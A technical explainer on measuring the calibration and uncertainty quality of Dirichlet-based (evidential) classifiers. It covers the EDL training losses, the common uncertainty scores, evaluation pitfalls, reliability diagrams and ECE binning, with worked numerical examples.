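# Measuring the calibration and uncertainty quality of Dirichlet-based classifiers

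## What a Dirichlet-based classifier outputs and what is asked of its uncertainty

A Dirichlet-based classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into K classes and outputs, for each input, a distribution over the possible class probabilities. An ordinary classifier gives a single set of probabilities for a photograph, say 93% cat, 3% dog and 3% fox. A Dirichlet-based classifier gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over such sets. This distribution may be concentrated around one set or spread so widely that almost any set remains plausible. Designers intend its width to show how well the training data support the answer.

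*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced evidential deep learning (EDL), and *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) introduced prior networks. These two papers set the pattern for Dirichlet-based classifiers. Other methods get a spread of class probabilities by training several networks, or by running one network many times with random parts switched off. A Dirichlet-based classifier needs only one pass through one network. This takes less computation, but it is useful only if the resulting uncertainty is related to the network's errors.

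### From softmax to a Dirichlet distribution

The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For three classes with logits (3.33, 0, 0), the exponentials are about 28, 1 and 1, which sum to 30, so the probabilities are (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Adding 2.30 to every logit raises the exponentials to about 280, 10 and 10, but the probabilities don't change, because softmax depends only on the ratios between the exponentials and not on their overall size.

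A Dirichlet distribution has a place for both. It takes K positive numbers, the concentration parameters $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K)$, and gives each set of class probabilities $p$ the density

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to real numbers. The sum $S$ is the strength; many papers write it $\alpha_0$ and speak of precision. The average of the distribution, or mean prediction, is $\hat p_k = \alpha_k / S$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest $\hat p_k$. The variance of $p_k$ is $\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)/(S+1)$, so for a fixed mean the distribution narrows as the strength grows.

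Malinin and Gales pointed out that a softmax network already fits this scheme. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the softmax output is exactly the mean of the Dirichlet. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on that mean, so training leaves the strength undetermined. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to treat the softmax classifier as a special case of a simplified EDL. Moving from softmax to a Dirichlet therefore changes little in the network, but the strength becomes an output and the loss has to depend on it.

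In standard EDL, a non-negative function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, converts the last layer's outputs into evidence values $e_k \geq 0$. Each concentration parameter is $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. For example, if the last layer produces (27, −4, −2), the evidence is (27, 0, 0) and $\alpha = (28, 1, 1)$. The strength is 30 and the mean prediction is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), the same as in the softmax example. The Dirichlet also describes the spread around that mean. The standard deviation of $p_1$ is about 0.045, and the probability that $p_1$ exceeds 0.9 is about 80%. Under the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to no evidence, that probability is 1%.

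The word "evidence" suggests counts, and this reading has a basis in Bayes' rule. The rule updates a Dirichlet by adding the number of observed labels of each class to its parameters (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021, *Prior and Posterior Networks*). For example, starting from (1, 1, 1) and observing 27 labels of the first class and none of the others gives (28, 1, 1). But a classifier's last layer outputs the 27 without counting training examples that resemble the input, and only training connects that number with the data.

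Sensoy and colleagues took their vocabulary from subjective logic, a theory of opinions based on incomplete evidence. The belief in class k is $e_k/S$. Subtracting the beliefs in all classes from 1 leaves the vacuity, $K/S$, which is the weight given to "I do not know". In the example, the belief in the first class is 0.9 and the vacuity is 0.1. The mean prediction for a class is its belief plus an equal share of the vacuity, which gives 0.933 for the first class.

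The added one in standard EDL keeps every $\alpha_k$ at or above one, so the confidence (the largest probability in the mean prediction) can never exceed $1 - (K-1)/S$. The output (28, 1, 1) is exactly at this limit. To reach a confidence of 0.99 with three classes, the network needs a strength of at least 200. With a thousand classes, even 0.9 takes a strength of nearly 10,000. Without the added one, this limit disappears, but, as Hayta and colleagues note, $K/S$ can then exceed one and no longer works as a share of belief.

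The reason to keep the extra number is clearest when the mean is uninformative. Both (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) have the mean (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), so a softmax output could not tell them apart. (1, 1, 1) is meant to indicate that the network has no basis for an answer, and (100, 100, 100) that inputs like this one split evenly among the classes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which no further data could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a coin flip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more information could remove, as when someone who speaks no Swahili has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail. EDL treats vacuity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but several critics dispute that it is one.

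### The training objective

A training set contains labels, and no label says how wide a Dirichlet ought to be. The loss has to produce the width indirectly. Write the true class as a vector $y$ with a one in its place and zeros elsewhere. Sensoy and colleagues start from the squared error $\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2$ and average it over all the class probabilities that the Dirichlet allows. The average splits into two parts:

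$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}$$

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, added up over classes. They considered two other losses, both built on cross-entropy, and rejected them because in their trials these produced excessively high belief and trained less stably. (Later authors do use the cross-entropy versions.)

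The weakness of the variance part is that, for a fixed mean, it shrinks as the strength grows, by the same amount whether the prediction is right or wrong. Sensoy and colleagues describe how evidence for wrong classes then builds up. A network trained on handwritten digits may learn to associate a large circle with zero, but some sixes contain the same circle. If there are few such sixes, weakening the link between circles and zero raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the misleading evidence stays.

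Their remedy is a further term, the evidence penalty. It first replaces the true class's concentration parameter by one, which gives a modified vector $\tilde\alpha$ containing only the evidence for wrong classes. It then adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between this modified Dirichlet and the flat one:

$$\lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big], \qquad \lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$$

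Here $t$ is the epoch, the number of the current pass through the training data, so the weight $\lambda_t$ rises to its full value over ten epochs. Without this warm-up, the network could converge early to the flat Dirichlet for every input it gets wrong and stop learning from those inputs.

Working the formulas through for a few outputs shows what each term contributes.

| Output $\alpha$ | True class | Squared error of the mean | Variance part | Penalty at full weight |
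| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | any | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 |
| (28, 1, 1) | first | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0 |
| (280, 10, 10) | first | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 2.20 |
| (28, 1, 1) | second | 1.807 | 0.004 | 4.11 |
| (280, 10, 10) | second | 1.807 | 0.0004 | 7.13 |

Without the penalty, (280, 10, 10) has a slightly lower loss than (28, 1, 1) in both cases, including the one where the prediction is wrong. With the penalty, the order reverses. The penalty is also large compared with the other values in the table. It raises the loss for a confident mistake from 1.81 to 5.92, while an output with no evidence has a loss of 0.83 with or without it. The penalty's weight therefore affects both accuracy and the uncertainty scores.

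Implementations differ considerably in how they apply the KL penalty. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the squared error and the warm-up but multiplies the KL term by an extra constant. In *probly*, a software package for comparing uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) raise the weight to 1.0 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but only to 0.01 over 5 epochs on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, apply the penalty to the full $\alpha$, including the true class's evidence. Under that version, a correct (28, 1, 1) would incur the penalty of 4.11, where the original formula gives zero. Two results labelled "EDL" may therefore come from different objectives, and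 a reader comparing them should check the penalty first.

### Prior networks and posterior networks

Two other families of classifiers obtain their Dirichlets differently. Malinin and Gales train a prior network towards explicit targets: a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class for ordinary training inputs, and the flat Dirichlet for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The designer chooses how sharp the first target is and has to supply the out-of-distribution inputs. A follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), reverses the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, objected that no finite set of out-of-distribution inputs can represent everything a classifier might encounter. Their posterior network maps each input to a point in a low-dimensional space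 and estimates, for every class, how densely that class's training examples lie around the point. Then $\alpha_k = 1 + N_k \times \text{density}_k$, where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class k. Because a density integrates to one, each class has $N_k$ units of evidence to distribute over the whole space, so high evidence near the training data forces low evidence elsewhere. This comes closer to counting than EDL does, although the mapping can still place an unfamiliar input next to familiar ones. Ulmer and colleagues use the name "prior networks" more broadly, as an umbrella term that includes EDL.

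### Calibration and ranking quality

However the Dirichlet arises, people ask two separate things of the uncertainty that comes with it.

Calibration concerns the values of the stated probabilities. If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. Ranking quality concerns only the order of the uncertainty scores, which should be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. A clinic that weighs the harm of a missed tumour against the harm of a biopsy needs calibrated probabilities, because it multiplies each harm by its probability. If the clinic only wants to choose which tenth of its scans a second doctor should read, a good ranking is enough.

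Suppose 20 of 100 emails are spam, and a classifier labels every message "not spam" with confidence 0.8. It is right 80 times out of 100, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its scores are all equal, using them to choose half of the messages for a human to check would leave the error rate among the rest at about 20%. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) warn in *Beyond temperature scaling* that a classifier which always predicts the overall class frequencies scores almost perfectly on the usual calibration measures.

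A second classifier is also right 80 times. It gives 50 messages confidence 0.99 and gets all of them right, and it gives the other 50 confidence 0.95 and gets 30 right. Its calibration is poor, since 0.95 should have been 0.6. But all 20 errors are in the less confident half, so a human who checks that half will catch every one.

The second classifier's fault is easier to repair. Replacing its scores of 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0.6 is enough, and some held-out labelled data would reveal this correction. No such relabelling helps the first classifier, because its scores do not rank right predictions above wrong ones. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the general statement for two common measures. A strictly increasing change of scale does not affect AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right prediction outranks a randomly drawn wrong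 one, but it can improve or worsen the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probability and outcome.

Experiments on other kinds of classifier are consistent with the algebra. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, to three image networks. Calibration improved each time, but the networks' ability to set aside their own errors hardly changed. It can change slightly because, with three or more classes, temperature scaling sometimes changes how inputs rank by confidence. At a temperature of 2, the outputs (0.69, 0.31, 0) and (0.79, 0.105, 0.105) change in confidence from 0.69 and 0.79 to 0.60 and 0.58, which reverses their order. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports large gains in calibration but mostly marginal gains in setting aside errors for models that analyse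 program code. Across large language models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between calibration error and AUROC was generally low and sometimes near zero. None of these studies tested Dirichlet-based classifiers, but the argument about changes of scale does not depend on where the scores come from.

Calibration in this sense applies only to the mean prediction of a Dirichlet, because only the mean gives a probability that can be checked against the labels. The outputs (28, 1, 1) and (280, 10, 10) both have confidence 0.933, so a calibration check does not distinguish them, although the second has ten times the strength. Their vacuities do differ, at 0.1 and 0.01. But vacuity is not a probability of error (the mean prediction implies a 6.7% chance of error for both outputs), so there is no error frequency it should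 match, and it can only rank predictions. A Dirichlet-based classifier may therefore have a well-calibrated mean and a vacuity that ranks errors poorly, or the reverse, so an evaluation has to specify both the score and the property it tests.

### "Dirichlet calibration" is a different thing

Anyone searching for work on the calibration of Dirichlet-based classifiers will soon find "Dirichlet calibration", a method for correcting the probabilities of any classifier after training. Kull and colleagues propose it in the same paper as their warning about class frequencies. The method applies a linear layer and a softmax to the logarithm of the predicted probabilities $q$, giving $\mathrm{softmax}(W \ln q + b)$, with the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ fitted to held-out data. Its name comes from the assumption in its derivation that the predicted probability vectors for inputs of any one true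 class follow a Dirichlet distribution. The output is an ordinary set of class probabilities, without evidence or strength.

Rabanser and Papernot also confuse the two when they describe Dirichlet calibration as interpreting the logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which fits EDL better than it fits Kull and colleagues' procedure. Dirichlet calibration can still be applied to a Dirichlet-based classifier, since it can correct the mean prediction of any classifier. The corrected probabilities then no longer equal $\alpha/S$ for the $\alpha$ that the network produced, and the vacuity does not change.

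## Choosing the uncertainty score: confidence, entropy, vacuity and variance

A calibration or ranking test needs one number for each input, and a Dirichlet distribution yields several. Its K concentration parameters amount to a mean prediction and a strength, which together determine the whole distribution, including every variance and covariance. The scores therefore differ only in how they combine the mean with the strength, and some ignore one of the two. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) treats the Dirichlet's dependence on these two quantities as a rigidity. A given mean and strength allow only one pattern of variances and covariances, whereas running one network many times with random parts switched off can produce quite different patterns of disagreement between runs for two inputs with the same average prediction.

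### The formulas

Seven scores are common. In the table, $\psi$ is the digamma function (the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$), $B(\alpha) = \prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k) / \Gamma(S)$, and logarithms are natural.

| Score | Formula | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | $\max_k \hat p_k$ | mean |
| Predictive entropy | $-\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k$ | mean |
| Expected entropy | $\psi(S+1) - \sum_k \hat p_k \, \psi(\alpha_k + 1)$ | mean and strength |
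| Mutual information | predictive entropy − expected entropy | mean and strength |
| Differential entropy | $\ln B(\alpha) + (S-K)\psi(S) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\psi(\alpha_k)$ | mean and strength |
| Vacuity | $K/S$ | strength |
| Total variance | $(1 - \sum_k \hat p_k^2)/(S+1)$ | mean and strength |

Confidence and predictive entropy depend only on the mean, so they can also be computed for an ordinary softmax classifier. With two classes they always rank inputs in the same order, but with three or more they can disagree. For example, the output (10, 10, 1) has confidence 0.476 and entropy 0.85, while (10, 5, 5) has confidence 0.5 and entropy 1.04, so (10, 10, 1) is less certain by confidence but more certain by entropy. If both means are right, confidence gives the better ranking because the chance of error is exactly one minus the confidence, or 52% for (10, 10, 1) and 50% for (10, 5,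 5).

Expected entropy is the average entropy of class distributions drawn from the Dirichlet. It is close to the predictive entropy when nearly every draw spreads its probability evenly across the classes, but much lower when each draw puts most of its probability on one class and that class varies between draws. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, which is how much observing one label would reveal about the true class probabilities. Many papers treat expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, though critics dispute that mutual information measures lack of knowledge.

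When all the concentration parameters are large, mutual information is close to $(K-1)/(2(S+1))$. This approximation doesn't depend on the mean, so for well-supported predictions mutual information ranks inputs much as vacuity does.

Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet, where it equals −0.693 with three classes, and it falls without limit as the distribution narrows. Its values have no natural zero, so only their order can be used.

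Total variance is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. It equals the variance part of the loss that Sensoy and colleagues use, so EDL training penalizes it directly. It is different from the variance of the label. *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) proposes a variance-based alternative to the two entropies, modelled on the law of total variance as used in regression. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on Earth system science, derives the same split for each class of a Dirichlet. The variance of the label is $\hat p_k(1 - \hat p_k)$, of which a share $1/(S+1)$ comes from the spread of the Dirichlet and the remaining $S/(S+1)$ from randomness in the label.

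In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), "total uncertainty" means the label variance summed over classes. For a Dirichlet that sum is $1 - \sum_k \hat p_k^2$, which does not depend on the strength. For α = (2, 2, 2) it is 0.667, whereas the total variance of the class probabilities is 0.095.

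Software can also pair incompatible scores. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues report predictive entropy as the total uncertainty of an EDL classifier and vacuity as its epistemic uncertainty, but vacuity is not a component of predictive entropy. For a flat Dirichlet over two classes, the predictive entropy is 0.693 and the vacuity is 1, so subtracting vacuity from entropy would give a negative aleatoric uncertainty.

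### Three outputs worked through

Three outputs with three classes are enough to make the scores disagree. For (2, 2, 2), the predictive entropy is $\ln 3 = 1.099$. With whole-number parameters, each digamma value is a sum of fractions minus a constant, and the constants cancel. The expected entropy is therefore

$$\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac16\right) - \left(1 + \tfrac12\right) = 0.950$$

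and the mutual information is 1.099 − 0.950 = 0.149. The same steps give the other rows.

| Output α | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Vacuity | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.950 | 0.149 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.082 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.933 | 0.291 | 0.263 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

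A prediction with lower vacuity can be more likely to be wrong. The output (20, 20, 20) has the lowest vacuity in the table, and (28, 1, 1) has twice as much. If their means are right, the classifier will be wrong two times in three on the first, whichever class it picks, but only one time in fifteen on the second. A system that rejected the most vacuous predictions first would still discard (28, 1, 1) before (20, 20, 20).

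Mutual information ranks the two outputs in the same order as vacuity, as the approximation above suggests. Total variance reverses the order because its numerator is about five times larger for (20, 20, 20) than for (28, 1, 1), while its denominator is only about twice as large. The "epistemic uncertainty" reported for the same classifier in two papers can therefore rank two inputs in opposite orders if one paper uses mutual information and the other uses variance. This matters for systems that abstain based on variance.

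These objections don't apply when vacuity is used to show why a prediction is uncertain. Hu and Khan (2021) illustrate this use in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* with a classifier trained to label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Ideally, it would output (50, 50) for a review that calls the restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price, and (1, 1) for a sentence about deep learning. These outputs differ only in strength, which gives them vacuities of 0.02 and 1. For the mixed review, they also use dissonance, a score from subjective logic that is high when similar amounts of evidence support different classes. Dissonance is 0.98 for (50, 50) and 0 for (1, 1).

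The example also shows that vacuity can predict errors poorly for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality. Mixed reviews produce many errors, but an ideal classifier gives them low vacuity. If most of the errors in a test set come from such inputs, vacuity will rank errors badly even though it behaves as Hu and Khan require. It should do better where errors come from unfamiliar inputs. Confidence or predictive entropy is therefore a better starting point for judging whether a particular prediction is right, while vacuity is a claim about evidence that needs its own test.

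Confidence is also the only one of the seven that states a probability of being right. The other six can at most rank predictions.

### One minus vacuity is not a confidence

Vacuity runs from zero to one in standard EDL, but subtracting it from one does not give a confidence suitable for a calibration test. For Dirichlet parameters (20, 20, 20), the result is 0.95. If the mean is right, the accuracy is 0.333, so the test would show a gap of 0.617 even though the class probabilities are exactly right.

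One minus the vacuity is the sum of the beliefs in all classes, including those the classifier did not choose, so evidence for a rival class raises it as much as evidence for the predicted class does. For (20, 20, 20), one minus the vacuity and the dissonance are both 0.95, so a confidence score defined this way would consist entirely of conflicting evidence.

The error can go either way. Writing $m$ for the predicted class, a little algebra gives

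$$\left(1 - \frac{K}{S}\right) - \hat p_m = \frac{\sum_{k \neq m} e_k - 1}{S}$$

One minus the vacuity is therefore higher than the confidence when the evidence for the other classes totals more than one, and lower when it totals less than one. For (28, 1, 1), the other classes have no evidence, so one minus the vacuity is 0.90, while the confidence is 0.933. For the flat (1, 1, 1), it is zero, although a random guess among three equally likely classes is right a third of the time.

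*Multi-view Random-set Learning* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this substitution for some of the classifiers it compares. These classifiers combine several kinds of data about the same item, such as the text and audio of a conversation. The paper compares a new method with eight evidential baselines on eight datasets and reports the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the evidential baselines, it uses one minus the uncertainty as confidence, where each baseline computes the uncertainty from the strength of its evidence. It justifies this choice on the grounds that this is each method's own uncertainty measure and that stronger evidence should mean higher confidence. For the new method and three non-evidential ones, it uses the largest class probability.

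Zuo and colleagues also publish a second set of results that uses the largest probability for every method, with the same trained models and predictions. Changing only the definition of confidence changes some results substantially. For a baseline called TMC, ECE rises from 8.82% to 38.35% on a dataset of microbial species, and falls from 17.89% to 10.57% on MELD, a dataset of conversations labelled by sentiment. Across all eight baselines and eight datasets, ECE is higher with the largest probability in 47 of the 64 comparisons, so the original definition usually made the baselines look better calibrated. The new method has the lowest ECE on five of the eight datasets under either definition.

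The new method keeps its lead, but the order of the others changes. On the microbial data, TMC goes from the second-lowest ECE of the twelve methods to the second-highest. Its class probabilities there are off by 38 points on average, but a reader who saw only the 8.82% might think they were roughly right. It is worth checking which quantity went into the confidence bins before comparing calibration results across papers.

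### Vacuity depends on the number of classes

Standard EDL adds one to the evidence for every class, so the same evidence gives a higher vacuity when there are more classes. If one class has 27 units of evidence and the others have none, the vacuity is 0.10 with three classes, 0.27 with ten and 0.79 with a hundred, while the confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.76 and then 0.22. The results of Zuo and colleagues on a dataset of 100 leaf species look like an extreme case. TMC classifies 87.6% of the leaves correctly, but its ECE, computed with the largest probability as the confidence, is 85.4%, which suggests an average confidence of only about 2%.

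This does not change the ranking for a single classifier with a fixed list of classes, but it causes problems when a test compares inputs with different numbers of classes. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found such a test in work on language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where each answer letter serves as a class. The test checks whether vacuity is higher for questions from an unfamiliar dataset than for questions like those in training. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn unfamiliar question has higher vacuity than a randomly drawn familiar one.

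McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B with standard EDL on four-option questions and used four-option science questions from another dataset as the unfamiliar ones. When both sets were scored with four classes, vacuity reached an AUROC of 0.581, not far above chance. Adding an empty fifth class to the unfamiliar questions alone raised it to 0.851, and scoring them with eight classes raised it to 0.926, although the model's answers had not changed. When McNamara added the same empty classes to both sets, AUROC stayed at exactly 0.581. This is because adding $m$ empty classes changes a vacuity $u$ to $u(K+m)/(K+mu)$, which increases with $u$ and so preserves the order of the inputs if applied to all of them.

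McNamara found this mismatch in the released code for IB-EDL, a variant of EDL, and in two related code bases. The code scored questions from the ARC dataset as if they had five options, although 99.5% of them have four. Correcting this lowered IB-EDL's AUROC on the easier ARC questions from 0.961 to 0.596. Comparisons between methods within each of those papers remain fair, since every method had the same advantage, but the absolute figures overstate how well vacuity detects unfamiliar questions.

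Dividing the entropy by $\ln K$, a common way to scale it to between zero and one, does not reliably fix the problem. In the released code, the spurious fifth option received evidence from the network, which also changed the class probabilities. McNamara's remedy is to score both sides with the same number of classes.

Adding one to each class's evidence is a choice. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) criticizes it because, with a hundred classes, 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give that class a probability of only about 0.5. The paper replaces the one with an adjustable constant $\lambda$, so that $\alpha_k = e_k + \lambda$ and the vacuity becomes $\lambda K/S$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.91 and lowers the vacuity from 0.5 to 0.09. The same vacuity can therefore mean different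 things in different implementations, even when the number of classes is the same.

The numerator of vacuity has to change with the constant so that an output with no evidence still has a vacuity of one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an unchanged $K/S$ would give that output a value of 10. A softmax classifier read as a Dirichlet has no added constant, and $K/S$ for the parameters (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) is 4.3. Hayta and colleagues call $K/S$ an "inverse-concentration diagnostic" in this case. In their experiments, they add one to each parameter before computing vacuity, which restores the upper limit of one without changing the order of the inputs. Subtracting an uncorrected $K/S$ from one can give a negative "confidence".

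### Strength can differ by class

Even with the classes and the constant fixed, strength may depend on which class an input belongs to. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, trained EDL classifiers on five datasets of text and images. They then used simple classifiers, such as decision trees, to predict the true class from the strength of each test prediction alone, without the class probabilities.

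On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the strength alone gave an accuracy of 0.94, the same as the original network. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, the best simple classifier reached 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the network. The effect was weaker on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where the strength alone gave 0.38, compared with 0.98 for the network and roughly 0.1 for random guessing.

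On the film reviews, the strength had nearly the same value for every prediction of a given class. Suppose a classifier gives every "positive" prediction a vacuity of 0.1 and every "negative" one a vacuity of 0.2. Rejecting the most vacuous predictions then removes the negative ones first. Vacuity can't distinguish wrong positive predictions from correct ones, so the error rate among them stays the same. If the negative predictions are wrong more often, vacuity will still appear to rank errors better than chance over the whole test set.

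Davies and colleagues connect the pattern with how often the network misses each class. Over 90 networks trained on the digits, they compared the recall of each digit, which is the share of its examples that the network labels correctly, with the uncertainty the network gave it. The correlation was −0.9975, so the digits that the networks missed more often had higher uncertainty. (The paper refers to the plotted quantity as both uncertainty and strength, but the negative sign fits uncertainty.)

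They suspect that the evidence penalty is the cause. Where two classes overlap, evidence for either one is often wrong, so the penalty reduces it. Vacuity then rises with confusion between classes, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to a lack of evidence. They support this explanation with results from prior networks and EDL-GEN, a successor of EDL that generates its own out-of-distribution training inputs. The correlations for these methods were only −0.40 and −0.49, and strength alone identified about 15% of the digits.

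This comparison does not isolate the penalty, because EDL-GEN also has a KL term that suppresses evidence for wrong classes. Unlike standard EDL, both EDL-GEN and prior networks train on out-of-distribution inputs. The results are better evidence that such inputs weaken the link between class and strength than that the penalty creates it. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can look for the effect by plotting vacuity separately for each predicted class and measuring how well it ranks errors within each one. If vacuity ranks errors well over the whole test set but no better than chance within each predicted class, its ranking only reflects differences in error rate between those classes.

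## Drawing a reliability diagram and measuring calibration error

A calibration test compares confidence with the share of predictions that are right. A reliability diagram shows this comparison at each level of confidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists were tabulating their forecasts this way by 1920, as Błasiok and Nakkiran recount in *Smooth ECE* (2024). The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number.

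### Drawing the diagram

For a Dirichlet-based classifier, the procedure has six steps, most of which follow Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki.

1. Set aside labelled data that played no part in training or in choosing settings such as the weight of the evidence penalty. Anyone who also corrects the probabilities after training, for example by temperature scaling, needs another separate set for that.
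2. For each of these inputs, compute the mean prediction $\alpha/S$ and read off the predicted class and its confidence. Record whether the prediction is right.
3. Divide the range of confidence into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and put each prediction in its bin.
4. For each bin that is not empty, calculate the accuracy and the mean confidence.
5. Plot accuracy against mean confidence, with one point per bin, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.
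6. Below the diagram, draw two histograms of confidence, one for right predictions and one for wrong ones.

A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence. For example, predictions with a mean confidence of 0.9 might be right only 75% of the time. A point above the diagonal indicates underconfidence. Softmax classifiers trained with cross-entropy are typically overconfident, according to Kull and colleagues, while standard EDL can be very underconfident when there are many classes. On the leaf species, TMC has high accuracy but an average confidence of about 2%, which would put its points near the top left corner.

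Plotting each bin at its midpoint can create a false gap. Suppose the predictions between 0.9 and 1 have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.98. They are slightly overconfident, but a point at 0.95 would lie above the diagonal. (Some papers put entropy on the horizontal axis, which leaves no diagonal to compare with.)

The histograms show how many predictions fall at each confidence level, which the reliability diagram does not. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki check whether correct predictions dominate at high confidence and incorrect ones cluster at lower confidence. They cite ten EDL papers that rely mainly or entirely on ECE, and only three that examine calibration in more detail.

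### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into three bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 450 | 50 |

The diagram has two points above the diagonal and one below it, so the classifier is underconfident on its lower-confidence predictions and overconfident on the others. Comparing only the average confidence with the overall accuracy would not reveal this, because both are 0.81.

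ECE averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. The result is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. The absolute values prevent the gaps from cancelling, but they also discard the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) recovers the direction by splitting the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which add up to the total. In the example, each part is 0.025.

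The histograms show that 50 of the 190 errors, about a quarter, have a confidence near 0.95. Neither the diagram nor ECE shows this. If the top bin held 50 predictions instead of 500, with the same accuracy, its point on the diagram would be in the same place, but the bin would contain only five errors.

### The number and width of the bins

Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because underconfident and overconfident predictions in the same bin offset each other. In the example, merging the upper two bins lowers ECE from 0.05 to 0.02, and merging all three lowers it to zero. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) constructs an extreme case with 450 predictions at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at confidence 0.58, all correct. Ten equal-width bins put both groups between 0.5 and 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy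 is 0.55. ECE is therefore 0.003, but it would be 0.465 if the two groups were in separate bins.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that even with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also looked for this effect in an ImageNet classifier. They corrected its confidences with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to held-out data, and then measured the error on 25,000 other images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice that with finer bins. Smaller bins also give noisier accuracies, which raises the measured error, so such an increase indicates hidden miscalibration only if it exceeds what noise would add.

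Bins can have equal width or contain equal numbers of predictions. Many networks give most of their predictions a confidence close to one, so with 10 to 20 equal-width bins, one or two determine most of the ECE, as Nixon and colleagues point out. Equal-count bins divide this crowded region more finely. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated classifiers with known calibration errors, based on four network architectures and three datasets, and found that every binned estimator it examined was more accurate with equal-count bins.

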